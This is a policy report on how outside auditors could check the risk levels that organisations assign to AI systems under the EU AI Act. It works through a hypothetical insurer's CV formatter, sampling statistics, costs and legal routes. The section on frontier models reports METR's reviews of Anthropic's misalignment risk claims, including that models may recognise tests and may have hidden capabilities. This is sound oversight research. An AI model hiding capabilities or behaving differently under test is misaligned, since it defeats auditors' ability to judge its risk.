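The Gujarat experiment supports using private auditors whom a public body assigns and pays from a common fund, with back-checks on their work. Organisations would pay a levy into the fund instead of hiring an auditor. The public body could group auditors by field and assign them at random within each group, so that each organisation gets an auditor who knows its field.

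In a back-check, a second auditor would reclassify a system without seeing the first auditor's result. If the authority rechecked a random fifth of an auditor's decisions, an auditor who had wrongly approved ten low risk levels would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). Back-checks could include a search of one department's invoices, to test whether the first auditor had looked for missing systems.

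The EU has already adopted part of this design for systems that the AI Office supervises, where the Commission, not the provider, chooses the notified body. The Commission can also withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does the work badly. But the provider still pays the notified body directly, and the arrangement has no random assignment or compulsory back-checks.

The experiment's findings apply only partly to AI. Two competent technicians measuring the particles in smoke should get similar readings, but two competent lawyers may disagree about the CV formatter's risk level. If auditors lost pay whenever a colleague disagreed, they might learn to give the conventional answer instead of the one they believed. An authority should therefore cut pay only for clear errors, such as failing to notice a missing applicant ranker or a scoring function, and treat reasonable disagreements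 as a sign that the guidelines need work.

Random assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from, which some countries may not have for years. Until then, an authority could at least approve the insurer's choice of auditor and require the insurer to explain any change of auditor after a critical report. Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, so the same design may achieve less where nobody has to act on an auditor's report.

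## What standards and access auditors would need

Rechecking an auditor's decisions is fair only if both auditors use the same criteria. Auditors of risk levels need criteria for deciding whether a level is correct, and rules about their own competence and conduct. Detailed rules already exist, but the only criteria are the text of the AI Act and the Commission's draft guidelines.

### Rules for the auditor

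The most useful overview of these rules is *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It sorts standards into five tiers, which are unrelated to the AI Act's risk levels.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accreditation bodies, which confirm that assessors are competent | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | Kinds of work for which an assessor can seek accreditation | Testing, inspection, certification |
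| 3 | Assessors who do one of these kinds of work | ISO/IEC 17021-1, 17065 and 17029 |
| 4 | Assessors who work on a particular subject | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 5 | The organisation, product or claim under assessment | ISO 9001, on quality management |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. The requirements cover the certifier's impartiality, its auditors' competence, and how they plan and carry out an audit.

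ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. It does not allow the people who evaluate a product to also decide whether to certify it. The technical report identifies 17065 as the preferred standard for outside assessment of high-risk AI, and the accreditation bodies agree.

ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds requirements for a narrower group, the bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's product page for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), links the standard's specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of this market.

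None of these three quite fits an audit of a risk level, which is neither a management system nor a product. ISO/IEC 17029, for bodies that check claims, fits better. Companies already hire such bodies to check their statements about greenhouse gas emissions, and a tier 4 standard, ISO 14064-3, explains how to do it. An emissions statement is similar to a risk level because the company prepares it about itself and usually wants a low result. But no tier 4 standard appears to exist for claims about AI risk levels, so somebody would have to write one.

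### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. If the hypothetical insurer had one, its customers would know that an outside body had found a working process for managing AI, with people responsible for it and a routine for correcting mistakes. The certificate would not show whether the insurer had put its CV formatter in the right risk category.

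Suppose the insurer's procedure requires a manager to fill in a form for each new AI tool and a compliance officer to sign it. The form for the formatter is complete, on time and signed. It describes the tool as changing only the layout of CVs, but the tool has been shortening long CVs for months. The certifier checks a selection of forms and finds that the procedure works, with no reason to run any CVs through the formatter. The standard also lets an organisation choose its own criteria for assessing risk, so the forms need not use the AI Act's categories.

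A reasonable argument for auditing processes is that the way a company develops and monitors its software may be the best available evidence of whether that software will stay safe. The technical report describes how notified bodies for medical devices used to insist on examining a software maker's full quality system, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The law no longer requires this, but according to the report, no known maker of software devices relies on product checks instead.

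A risk level is easier to check directly because it depends on a few facts about one system. An auditor can establish most of them by reading documents, asking users and trying the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might still save some of this work, because it gives the auditor a reason to trust the insurer's records.

### Harmonised standards

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, is also about management. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced its publication later that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October. Since then, a provider that follows the standard should benefit from the presumption that it complies with Article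 17.

Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Most of the other standards are still missing. The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By early December 2026, only quality management appeared to have a standard referenced in the Official Journal. The insurer can follow EN 18286 when deciding who is responsible for its applicant ranker, but it has no harmonised standard for deciding whether the ranker is accurate enough.

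The new standard also does little to help companies that want to assess their own biometric systems, because Article 43 requires them to apply standards for the system itself, such as standards for accuracy. A company that sells face identification for crowds therefore still needs a notified body.

Even the complete set of standards would not give an auditor a way to decide whether a system is high-risk, because all ten subjects concern how to meet the high-risk duties or check that a provider has met them.

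### Whether the guidelines are precise enough

The remaining standards, the Act and the guidelines, are precise enough for many of the questions an auditor would ask. Annex III lists recruitment, for example. Two auditors with the same evidence should agree on whether a tool scores applicants, or whether a brochure shows a teacher marking exams with the product.

Auditors could easily disagree about whether a summary "materially influences" a decision, or whether a task is "narrow". The Commission's examples give clear cases of systems that qualify and systems that don't. An auditor can compare a new system with these examples, but the comparison may not settle whether a system that falls between them qualifies.

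The guidelines are also meant for people who classify systems, so they don't give detailed instructions for collecting evidence. An auditor would have to decide how many years of sales material to read, how many users to interview, and how many recruiters must misuse a tool before the misuse counts as its real purpose. If each audit firm decides these for itself, the results will be as hard to compare as the platform audits of influencer advertising.

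A standard for audits of risk levels could settle these practical matters without changing the law. It could set a minimum amount of evidence and allow three opinions: the evidence supports the level, the evidence contradicts it, or the level is open to reasonable dispute. For a disputed level, the auditor would have to name the words in the Act that caused the doubt. The Commission could then see which words most often caused doubt and add examples. Auditors would also have to state which version of the guidelines they used, because the final text may differ from the draft.

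With these additions, auditors could catch clear mistakes, but they would still have no good basis for failing a provider on a borderline system.

### A minimal audit file for the CV formatter

The auditor's file on the insurer's CV formatter needs at least five entries.

| Entry | What the insurer supplies | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Instructions and design documents | Whether they agree with each other and describe the current version |
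| Marketing | The intranet page and training slides that present the tool to recruiters | Whether they promise more than a tidy layout |
| Actual use | Usage records and access to recruiters | What recruiters do with the output, and whether it also goes to the applicant ranker |
| Profiling | A list of everything the tool adds, removes or calculates | Whether any of it evaluates a person |
| Exemption condition | The written assessment and the entry in the EU database, both relying on "narrow procedural task" | Whether the other four entries support that condition |

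The insurer does not sell the formatter, so it has no brochures for it, but its internal publicity can contradict the instructions just as brochures can. The insurer would need to explain, for example, a training slide titled "Spot your best candidates faster".

The auditor can test the claim that the formatter only rearranges text. The insurer runs 300 old CVs through it, and a simple program lists every word missing from the output. Some losses will be harmless, such as a repeated heading, but if a period of parental leave has disappeared, the tool may be influencing who gets an interview. The sample should include plenty of long CVs, because a tool that shortens only long CVs could pass a test on one-page CVs.

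The profiling entry depends on what the formatter adds to a CV. If it reads the covering letter and adds "strong communicator", it is evaluating the applicant, which is profiling, and the system loses the exemption whatever the other entries contain. Copying "fluent in Polish" from one part of the CV to another is not profiling, because it only moves a fact. Adding the applicant's total years of experience is harder to judge, because the total is only arithmetic but recruiters might treat it as a score.

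The auditor might conclude that the evidence supports the exemption for the current version, as long as the formatter prepares CVs for human readers and not for the ranker. If the insurer instead claims that the formatter is not on the list, the last row would contain its reasons, which the auditor might have to get in an interview.

### Sampling a large inventory

An auditor can prepare a file like this for all six of the insurer's systems, but at a bank with 1,000 systems the auditor would have to choose a sample.

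If 5% of the labels in a large inventory are wrong, each randomly chosen label has a 95% chance of being right. The probability that a sample of 59 contains at least one wrong label is then:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

A sample of 59 is therefore the smallest that gives a 95% chance of including an error. Smaller inventories need smaller samples. If an inventory has 100 systems and five wrong labels, a sample of 45 is enough, because each correctly labelled system the auditor sets aside raises the share of errors among the rest.

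If the auditor examines 60 of the bank's systems and finds no wrong labels, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of all the labels are wrong, because a higher share would probably have produced at least one error in the sample. If the auditor finds one wrong label, the 5% limit rises to nearly 8%. When a sample contains no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so if the formatter preserves all the text in 300 random CVs, it probably alters fewer than 1% of such CVs.

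At this bank, a 5% limit allows up to 50 wrong labels, and one of them could be on a recruitment tool that screens thousands of people. An auditor should therefore examine every claimed exemption and every system that comes close to the Annex III list, and randomly sample the rest.

Auditors can find many more wrong labels by concentrating on doubtful systems. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 labels are wrong, and 45 of these are among 100 systems used in recruitment, lending and identity checks. A random sample of 60 from the whole inventory would contain about three wrong labels on average. A sample of 50 from the sensitive group and 10 from the other 900 would contain about 22. But even if the 10 ordinary systems were all labelled correctly, as many as 26% of the 900 could still have wrong labels. The auditor would also need to check around 60 of the ordinary systems to vouch for the whole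 inventory.

Sampling from the inventory cannot reveal systems that are missing from it. To find those, the auditor can borrow a method from accountants and sample tools from payment records, then check whether each one is in the inventory. If 5% of the tools in the payment records are missing from the inventory, a random sample of 59 will probably include at least one of them. Free tools that employees use on personal accounts do not appear in these records, so the auditor would also have to ask staff what they use.

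### Access to frontier models

An auditor can assess most of the insurer's systems using documents, interviews and test inputs. Auditors need much deeper access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because the risk of these models depends on what they can do and how they behave.

AI developers also set their own risk thresholds, separate from the AI Act's category for systemic risk. A typical safety policy commits a developer to stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain capability, and the developer judges whether the model has reached it. The developer can also revise the threshold, whereas an insurer that uses AI cannot change the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds since the previous report for two dangers: AI that automates AI research, and help with novel biological and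 chemical weapons. Revisions can be sensible, but an outside reviewer should check the threshold as well as the model.

The July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, but they must justify their choices. Signing is voluntary, and providers of models with systemic risk can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they give outside researchers free access to their models for safety testing, including versions with few safeguards.

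The code requires outsiders to test models but does not give them the authority to decide whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold.

### What METR could and could not establish

The evaluator METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much auditors depend on access. In its August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely. Its eight main claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and that review would score 0 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for separate technology.

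Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

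Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

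An auditor can therefore agree with a risk level and reject most of the reasons for it. The reasons matter because they determine how long the level will stay accurate. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model may not be safe. An auditor who approves the CV formatter only because nobody has connected it to the ranker should say so in the report.

METR had much more access for its next review. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Its other evaluators include Accenture, the consultancy that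 built Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor can thus accept a low estimate of harm and still question the assigned risk level. METR used a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive non-public data. Its review covered a different danger from the October review, so the better access may not have contributed to the sharper disagreement.

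Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning in METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Auditors of ordinary companies could do the same. An insurer may have good reasons to keep its pricing formula secret, but readers should know if an auditor's opinion depends on it.

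An auditor also needs a fixed version of the claim being audited. METR (2026) published two versions of its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Without a record of both versions, readers could not tell which claim METR had endorsed.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, doubts that companies' claims about losing control of AI are ready to be audited. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she considers them too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they evaluated.

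Her objection is strong for frontier models, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might resist human control. It applies much less to most risk levels under the AI Act. For example, if a company falsely claims that its tool only rearranges text, an auditor can disprove that in an afternoon.

### Levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so readers need to know how much confidence each one justifies. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, from "limited assurance", for which they do less work and report only that they noticed nothing wrong.

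Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. At the higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Labelling an audit with its level would stop a company from presenting a quick review of one document as a long investigation with access to staff and internal data.

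Audits of ordinary risk levels could use a simpler version. For a spelling checker, the auditor might read the inventory entry and ask one user what the tool does. A claimed exemption, such as one for a CV formatter, would require the full audit file, with tests. If an authority suspected that a company was hiding something, the auditor would get records directly from suppliers and customers, and might arrive without warning. The report on each system would state which of these checks the auditor had done, so that readers would not mistake a brief review for a full test.

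## How often audits would run and what they would cost

An audit report describes an AI system as it was when the auditor examined it. If the hypothetical insurer's CV formatter starts scoring applicants a month later, the report will still list it as exempt. Repeated audits would fix this, but "continuous" auditing can refer to several arrangements, which differ in cost and in the problems they detect.

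### Three meanings of "continuous"

Under a fixed interval, an auditor returns every year or two, whatever has happened in between. Platform audits under the Digital Services Act work this way. An authority can easily tell when a company has missed an audit, but a change made the day after an audit can go unnoticed until the next one.

Under a change-triggered arrangement, the auditor returns when a listed event happens, such as the release of a new feature. This avoids visits to unchanged systems, but the auditor will usually depend on the company to notice and report the event. The Act's rule on substantial modifications has the same weakness.

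Under constant monitoring, software records what a system does and an outsider can read the records at any time. This comes closest to what researchers call continuous auditing of AI, in which an electronic system automatically checks an AI system against the relevant norms and standards in real time or nearly so. The idea dates from 1989 in accounting. Because the software needs permanent access, it suits a company's internal auditors better than outsiders. Continuous auditing also needs rules that a computer can check. Software can test whether an error rate is below 5%, but not whether a task is "narrow".

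Berendt and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with monitoring throughout a system's life.

### What can change a risk level

A risk level depends on a system's purpose and on the wording of the law, so it can change without anyone touching the inventory.

| Event | Example | Where an auditor could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer finds a new use | A school marks exams with a writing assistant | Interviews with customers, support requests |
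| New marketing | A brochure starts to recommend a chat assistant for shortlisting applicants | Old and new sales material |
| A feature starts profiling people | A shift planner begins to rate each employee's reliability | Release notes, samples of output |
| A new model underneath | A document tool summarises text that it used to copy | Supplier notices, tests of both versions |
| An amendment to Annex III | The Commission adds motor insurance | The Official Journal |

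The European Commission can amend the list by delegated act, which does not require the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

A fall in accuracy usually doesn't change a system's risk level. If the insurer's fraud detector goes from flagging 2% of honest motor claims to flagging 8%, the insurer should repair it, but it is still minimal-risk because motor insurance is not on the list. If the applicant ranker becomes less accurate, it may breach the Act's accuracy requirement, but it is still high-risk. General-purpose models are different because their level depends on capability, but an improvement in performance, rather than a decline, could move one into the systemic-risk category.

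Software that monitors only accuracy and errors would therefore miss most of the events in the table. A company could also have it record the model version, any new kind of output, which departments use the system and which other systems receive its results. That would reveal some new uses and features, but not promises that salespeople make to customers, because usage logs don't record them.

### Two changes at the insurer

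Suppose the vendor replaces the language model behind the insurer's CV formatter in March. The old model copied every line of a CV, but the new one shortens long entries, a change nobody at the insurer asked for.

An auditor who visits every January would discover the change ten months later. An audit triggered by the change could start in March, but only if the vendor announces the replacement and the insurer reports it. Monitoring software would record the new version number the same day, but the auditor would still have to run old CVs through both versions and judge whether the missing text could affect who gets an interview, and so whether the exemption still applies.

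Suppose the Commission adds fraud detection in motor insurance to Annex III. The insurer's detector works as it did the day before, so monitoring software shows nothing unusual. But the detector is now on the list, and if it profiles claimants, the insurer cannot claim an exemption. An auditor on a yearly visit would notice this by using the current list. If amendments to the law triggered audits, every motor insurer with such a tool would need one at about the same time. A notice from the authority would be cheaper, since most of these insurers could recognise without an auditor that their tool is on the list.

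### Logs that the audited company can rewrite

Monitoring records are weak evidence if the audited company can change them. In November, the insurer might find that its formatter has been cutting CVs since March, and then delete the embarrassing months. Tamper-evident records would expose the deletion, and they can raise the evidence from grade 1 to grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. They work in four steps:

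1. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record. Changing one character of the record produces a different hash.
2. The software combines these into a single hash for the whole log.
3. The insurer sends that hash to an outside witness, for example every evening.
4. An auditor later recalculates it from the insurer's records. If the result differs from the witness's copy, someone has altered, added or removed a record.

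The witness never needs to see the CVs. Certificate transparency, a system for exposing false website security certificates, uses logs of this kind.

The method cannot detect a record that was false when the insurer first logged it. An intact log can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring project that made 4,734 observations of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 of the addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the beginning of the page.

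The same project found 298 changed pages, of which 294 were exactly as long as before. A tool that compared only lengths would have missed those 294. Software that checked only the length of the insurer's CVs could miss a formatter that replaced "headed a team" with "joined a team", since both have 13 characters.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. An auditor could then see, for example, that the insurer's log covers head office but not a branch that runs its own copy of the formatter.

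### What outside assessment costs

Nobody appears to have published a price for auditing a risk level. The closest figures are for the cost of meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, or of checking that they are met.

The trade-press article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which Mills attributes to the European Commission. According to Mills, the range covers the extra compliance costs of high-risk systems that already fall under product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems would cost more. It is therefore not an audit fee, and it would not fit the insurer's applicant ranker. Mills names no Commission document, and the range matches neither the conformity-assessment totals in the Commission's original cost study nor its 2025 estimates for the AI Act. Because its origin is unclear, the range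 is a poor basis for a budget.

The original study is the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the think tank CEPS and two partners carried out in 2020. It can be compared with BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list for assessments under Annex VII. BSI was not yet a notified body when it published these prices.

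| Item | European Commission's study | BSI's price list |
|---|---|---|
| Review of one system's technical documentation | €3,000–7,500 | At least €13,068 (three days at €4,356) |
| First audit of the quality management system | €32,550–65,100 | €2,390 a day |
| Yearly follow-up audit | About €9,000 | No separate price |
| Application fee | None included | €6,535 for up to ten sites |

BSI's minimum for the documentation is nearly twice the study's highest estimate. Most experts at a workshop for the study had already thought its €32 hourly labour cost was unrealistically low for AI specialists. In the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the European Commission's internal reviewers also complained that the draft impact assessment did not justify its cost levels or give their sources.

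The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Omnibus proposal, still started from the 2021 figures. It estimated from a survey of companies that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without harmonised standards. About 40% of respondents gave no figure, and the average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who answered, the average would be about 57%.

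Industry groups quote much higher totals. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) warns that a small or medium-sized company could face €319,000 in initial costs for one high-risk system. That is the top of the study's range for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system. In the study's breakdown, about €88,000 of it would go to outside assessors, and most of the rest would go to building the quality system, writing documents and employing someone to oversee compliance.

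CEPS, a think tank, objected to an earlier use of its figures in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) and stressed that only companies without a quality management system bear the full cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out of the official impact assessment because they believed most AI companies already had such a system. Haataja and Bryson therefore warn readers in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021) to treat the study and the impact assessment as separate sources.

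An audit of a risk level requires no new quality system. If an auditor needs one day to check a claimed exemption, the fee would be about €3,000 at the study's rate or €4,356 at BSI's. Either fee is still far more than the provider's cost of registering the exemption, which the European Commission estimated at €100 for 2.5 hours of work.

The total cost across Europe might be modest. Commission staff estimated that at most 1,485 companies would have exempt systems to register. Auditing one exemption at each company would cost between €4.5 million and €6.5 million in total. But their estimate leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, and it rests on a guess that at most a fifth of potentially high-risk systems would qualify for exemption. It also cannot include providers who deny that their systems are on the high-risk list.

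### Waiting times after the medical-device rules

If companies had to wait for an audit before releasing a product, the delay could cost more than the fee. The Commission's study acknowledged the cost of delayed market entry but did not estimate it.

The EU's medical-device rules show how such delays can arise. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) reports too little capacity at notified bodies, longer certification times and fewer devices on the market. To avoid shortages of devices, lawmakers extended the transition to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, more than ten years after they adopted the rules.

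Frequent mandatory reassessments were part of the problem. Assessors carry out surveillance audits every year, whatever a device's risk or its manufacturer's record. Certificates also expire, and the resulting peaks in recertification work take assessors away from new devices. The European Commission found that unannounced visits on a fixed schedule added little for manufacturers that consistently followed the rules. In December 2025, it proposed replacing recertification with periodic reviews.

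Checks triggered by changes also led to disputes, because nobody had agreed what counted as a "substantial" change. Audits of risk levels would need a short, concrete list of triggers to avoid this.

Checking a risk level takes much less work than assessing clinical evidence for a heart valve, so the queues for audits should be shorter. Queues could still form if many organisations had the same deadline and there were too few auditors. If audits took place after release, delays would leave some wrong risk levels in place for longer but would not keep correctly classified products off the market.

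### An inventory of 300 systems

Suppose a larger insurer has 300 AI systems and 10% of them change materially each quarter. Auditing every change would take 120 reviews a year (30 × 4). Auditing a random sample of 60 systems once a year would take half as many.

Suppose also that one change in ten alters the system's risk level, so 12 levels are altered each year. If the company reports every change, the auditors will review all 12. The yearly sample includes a fifth of the systems, so it would catch two or three. If the auditors drew a new random sample each year, they would take an average of four and a half years to reach an altered level. If they instead worked through the whole inventory every five years, the average would be two and a half years.

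Change-triggered reviews would find more altered risk levels than the sample if the company reported more than a fifth of the changes that altered a level. That threshold is easy to meet for new features and new models, which engineers normally record, but harder for a customer's new use or a careless brochure, which the engineers may never hear about.

Reviews of changes also miss any system that was given the wrong level at the start and has not changed since. If changes occur at random, about 197 of the 300 systems will go a year without one (300 × 0.9^4). The yearly sample would include about 39 of these 197.

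A mixed plan could partly fill both gaps. The company would send the auditor a short notice of each change, stating whether it involved a new use, new marketing, profiling or a new model. The auditor would spend half an hour on each of the 120 notices and fully review the 20 changes most likely to affect a level. It would also fully review 40 of the other systems, chosen at random. The table's figures are based on one day per full review, although a spelling checker would need minutes and a suspect recruitment tool perhaps a week.

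| Plan | Full reviews | Yearly cost at the study's rate | Yearly cost at BSI's rate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sample | 60 | €180,000 | €261,000 | About four-fifths of altered levels |
| Every change | 120 | €360,000 | €523,000 | Unreported changes, and old mistakes in unchanged systems |
| Mixed plan | 60 | €204,000 | €294,000 | Some unreported changes and some old mistakes |

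All three would also miss systems that are not in the inventory, so the auditor would need extra time to search payment records.

### Who would pay

The companies would normally pay, and those that sell AI would pass some of the cost on to their customers. A large insurer could probably afford any of these plans. The original insurer, with six systems, would pay between €18,000 and €26,000 for a one-day review of each.

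Small firms would pay more in proportion to their size, because some charges do not fall with company size. BSI gives companies in its smallest size class a 20% discount, but with the application fee and the three-day minimum, such a company would still pay €15,682 to have one system's documentation assessed, not including any audit of its quality management. Some people interviewed for the European Commission's study said they might avoid making regulated AI because of such costs. Compulsory audits of risk levels could still apply to those firms, because an auditor would have to confirm that their products were low-risk.

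Lawmakers could exempt some systems from routine audits and check them only after a complaint. The number of people a system affects would be a better basis for this exemption than the size of its maker, because a three-person start-up can sell a recruitment tool to hundreds of employers. If companies paid into a common fund, as in the design based on the Gujarat experiment, the levy could rise with turnover, so that large companies covered part of the cost for small ones.

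Companies that buy AI could share the cost of an audit. If 500 employers use the same recruitment tool, one audit of the vendor's classification could serve them all. Each employer would then only have to show that it uses the tool for the purpose the auditor examined.

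## Ways to fit audits of risk levels into the AI Act

The AI Act does not require any provider to have a risk level audited. Supporters of such audits can ask for a new legal requirement or make better use of powers that authorities and customers already have.

The European Commission can make some changes to the Act on its own, by delegated act. It consults national experts, adopts a text and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the text within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission holds most of these powers until August 2029, and they renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Any other change requires an amendment proposed by the Commission and accepted by both the Parliament and the Council. They took about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, with a deadline approaching, and more than three years to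 pass the original Act.

### Notified bodies for more of the listed uses

Article 43(6) lets the Commission move listed uses other than biometrics from internal control to all or part of the notified-body procedure in Annex VII. This existing power comes closest to what Berendt and colleagues want. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have adequate capacity and resources.

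Neither consideration favours a quick decision. There will be little evidence about internal control until providers have used it, which they do not have to do before December 2027. Assessors also cannot yet apply for designation to cover recruitment or welfare software. The Commission could open those areas with another delegated act, under Article 30(2), but assessors would then have to hire people who understand them. If the Commission waited for a year of evidence, notified bodies would be unlikely to start this work before 2029.

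At the hypothetical insurer, a notified body would examine the applicant ranker and the life-insurance pricing model, both of which the insurer already labels high-risk. It would not examine the CV formatter, because Article 43 covers only high-risk systems and the insurer has declared the formatter exempt.

The Commission could instead require only the part of Annex VII in which an assessor reviews the quality management system. An assessor who asked how the insurer classifies its AI might then learn about the formatter. The assessor could refuse to approve a careless classification procedure, but could not reclassify the formatter.

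### An audit as a condition of the exemption

Articles 6(6) and 6(7) let the Commission change the four conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption. The Commission might try to use these powers to require every provider that claims the exemption to have an outside audit.

Adding the audit as a fifth condition would not work, because a provider needs to meet only one of the conditions. The insurer could keep relying on "narrow procedural task" and never hire an auditor. The new condition would help only providers whose harmless systems meet none of the existing four.

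The Commission could instead reword each condition, for example to "a narrow procedural task, as confirmed by an independent auditor". Article 6(6) does allow it to modify the conditions, and Article 6(8) forbids only changes that lower the overall level of protection. But there are two strong objections:

- The Commission may use Article 6(6) only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. Such evidence is a reason to exempt more systems, and it is hard to see how it would justify a new hurdle.
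- A delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law. Making companies hire private auditors, and deciding who qualifies and who pays, looks like an essential choice. Lawmakers left the assessment to the provider in Article 6(4), which the Commission cannot amend by delegated act.

A compulsory audit introduced in this way would therefore probably be unlawful, although only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

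Article 6(7) is more useful, though it creates no audits. It obliges the Commission to delete a condition if solid evidence shows that keeping it would weaken the protection the Act provides. If authorities checked a random sample of exemptions and found that most claims of a "narrow procedural task" were wrong, the Commission would have good grounds to delete that condition. The insurer would then have to classify its formatter as high-risk or argue that it performs a "preparatory task" instead. Companies that had used the condition honestly would also lose the exemption.

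### Outside checks of exemption files

Lawmakers could avoid these legal doubts by amending Article 6(4). The amendment could require an outside auditor to approve each exemption file before the system is released, or require audits of a random sample of the files afterwards.

Requiring approval before release would protect people from the first day, but it could cause queues. The Commission estimates that up to 1,485 companies would have exempt systems to register, and many would need an auditor at about the same time. Auditing a random tenth of those companies each year would take only about 150 audits across the EU.

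The amendment would also need to add the audit to the Act's list of duties that carry fines. Otherwise, national authorities could not impose the Act's standard fines on a provider that skipped it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has already extended this list to include the original provider's duty to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one.

An auditor would see the CV formatter only if the insurer claimed the exemption. If the insurer instead described it as document software outside the Annex III list, there would be no file to audit. Lawmakers could close this gap by also requiring a short written assessment for any system that a provider builds for one of the eight areas but considers outside the list. This would cover the formatter however the insurer described it, and probably the face verification system too. A general spelling checker would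 still need no assessment.

The political obstacle may be larger than the legal one. Lawmakers have only just shortened the registration form for exempt systems, and requiring audits would place a much greater burden on the same companies.

### A yearly audit of the whole organisation

Only an audit of the whole organisation would routinely cover all six of the insurer's systems. It would be modelled on the yearly platform audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act.

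Lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to require organisations to keep an inventory of their AI, give the auditor access to staff and payment records, and correct or justify any disputed risk level by a deadline. They would also have to decide which organisations to include. The Digital Services Act audits cover a small number of companies, while almost every large employer uses AI.

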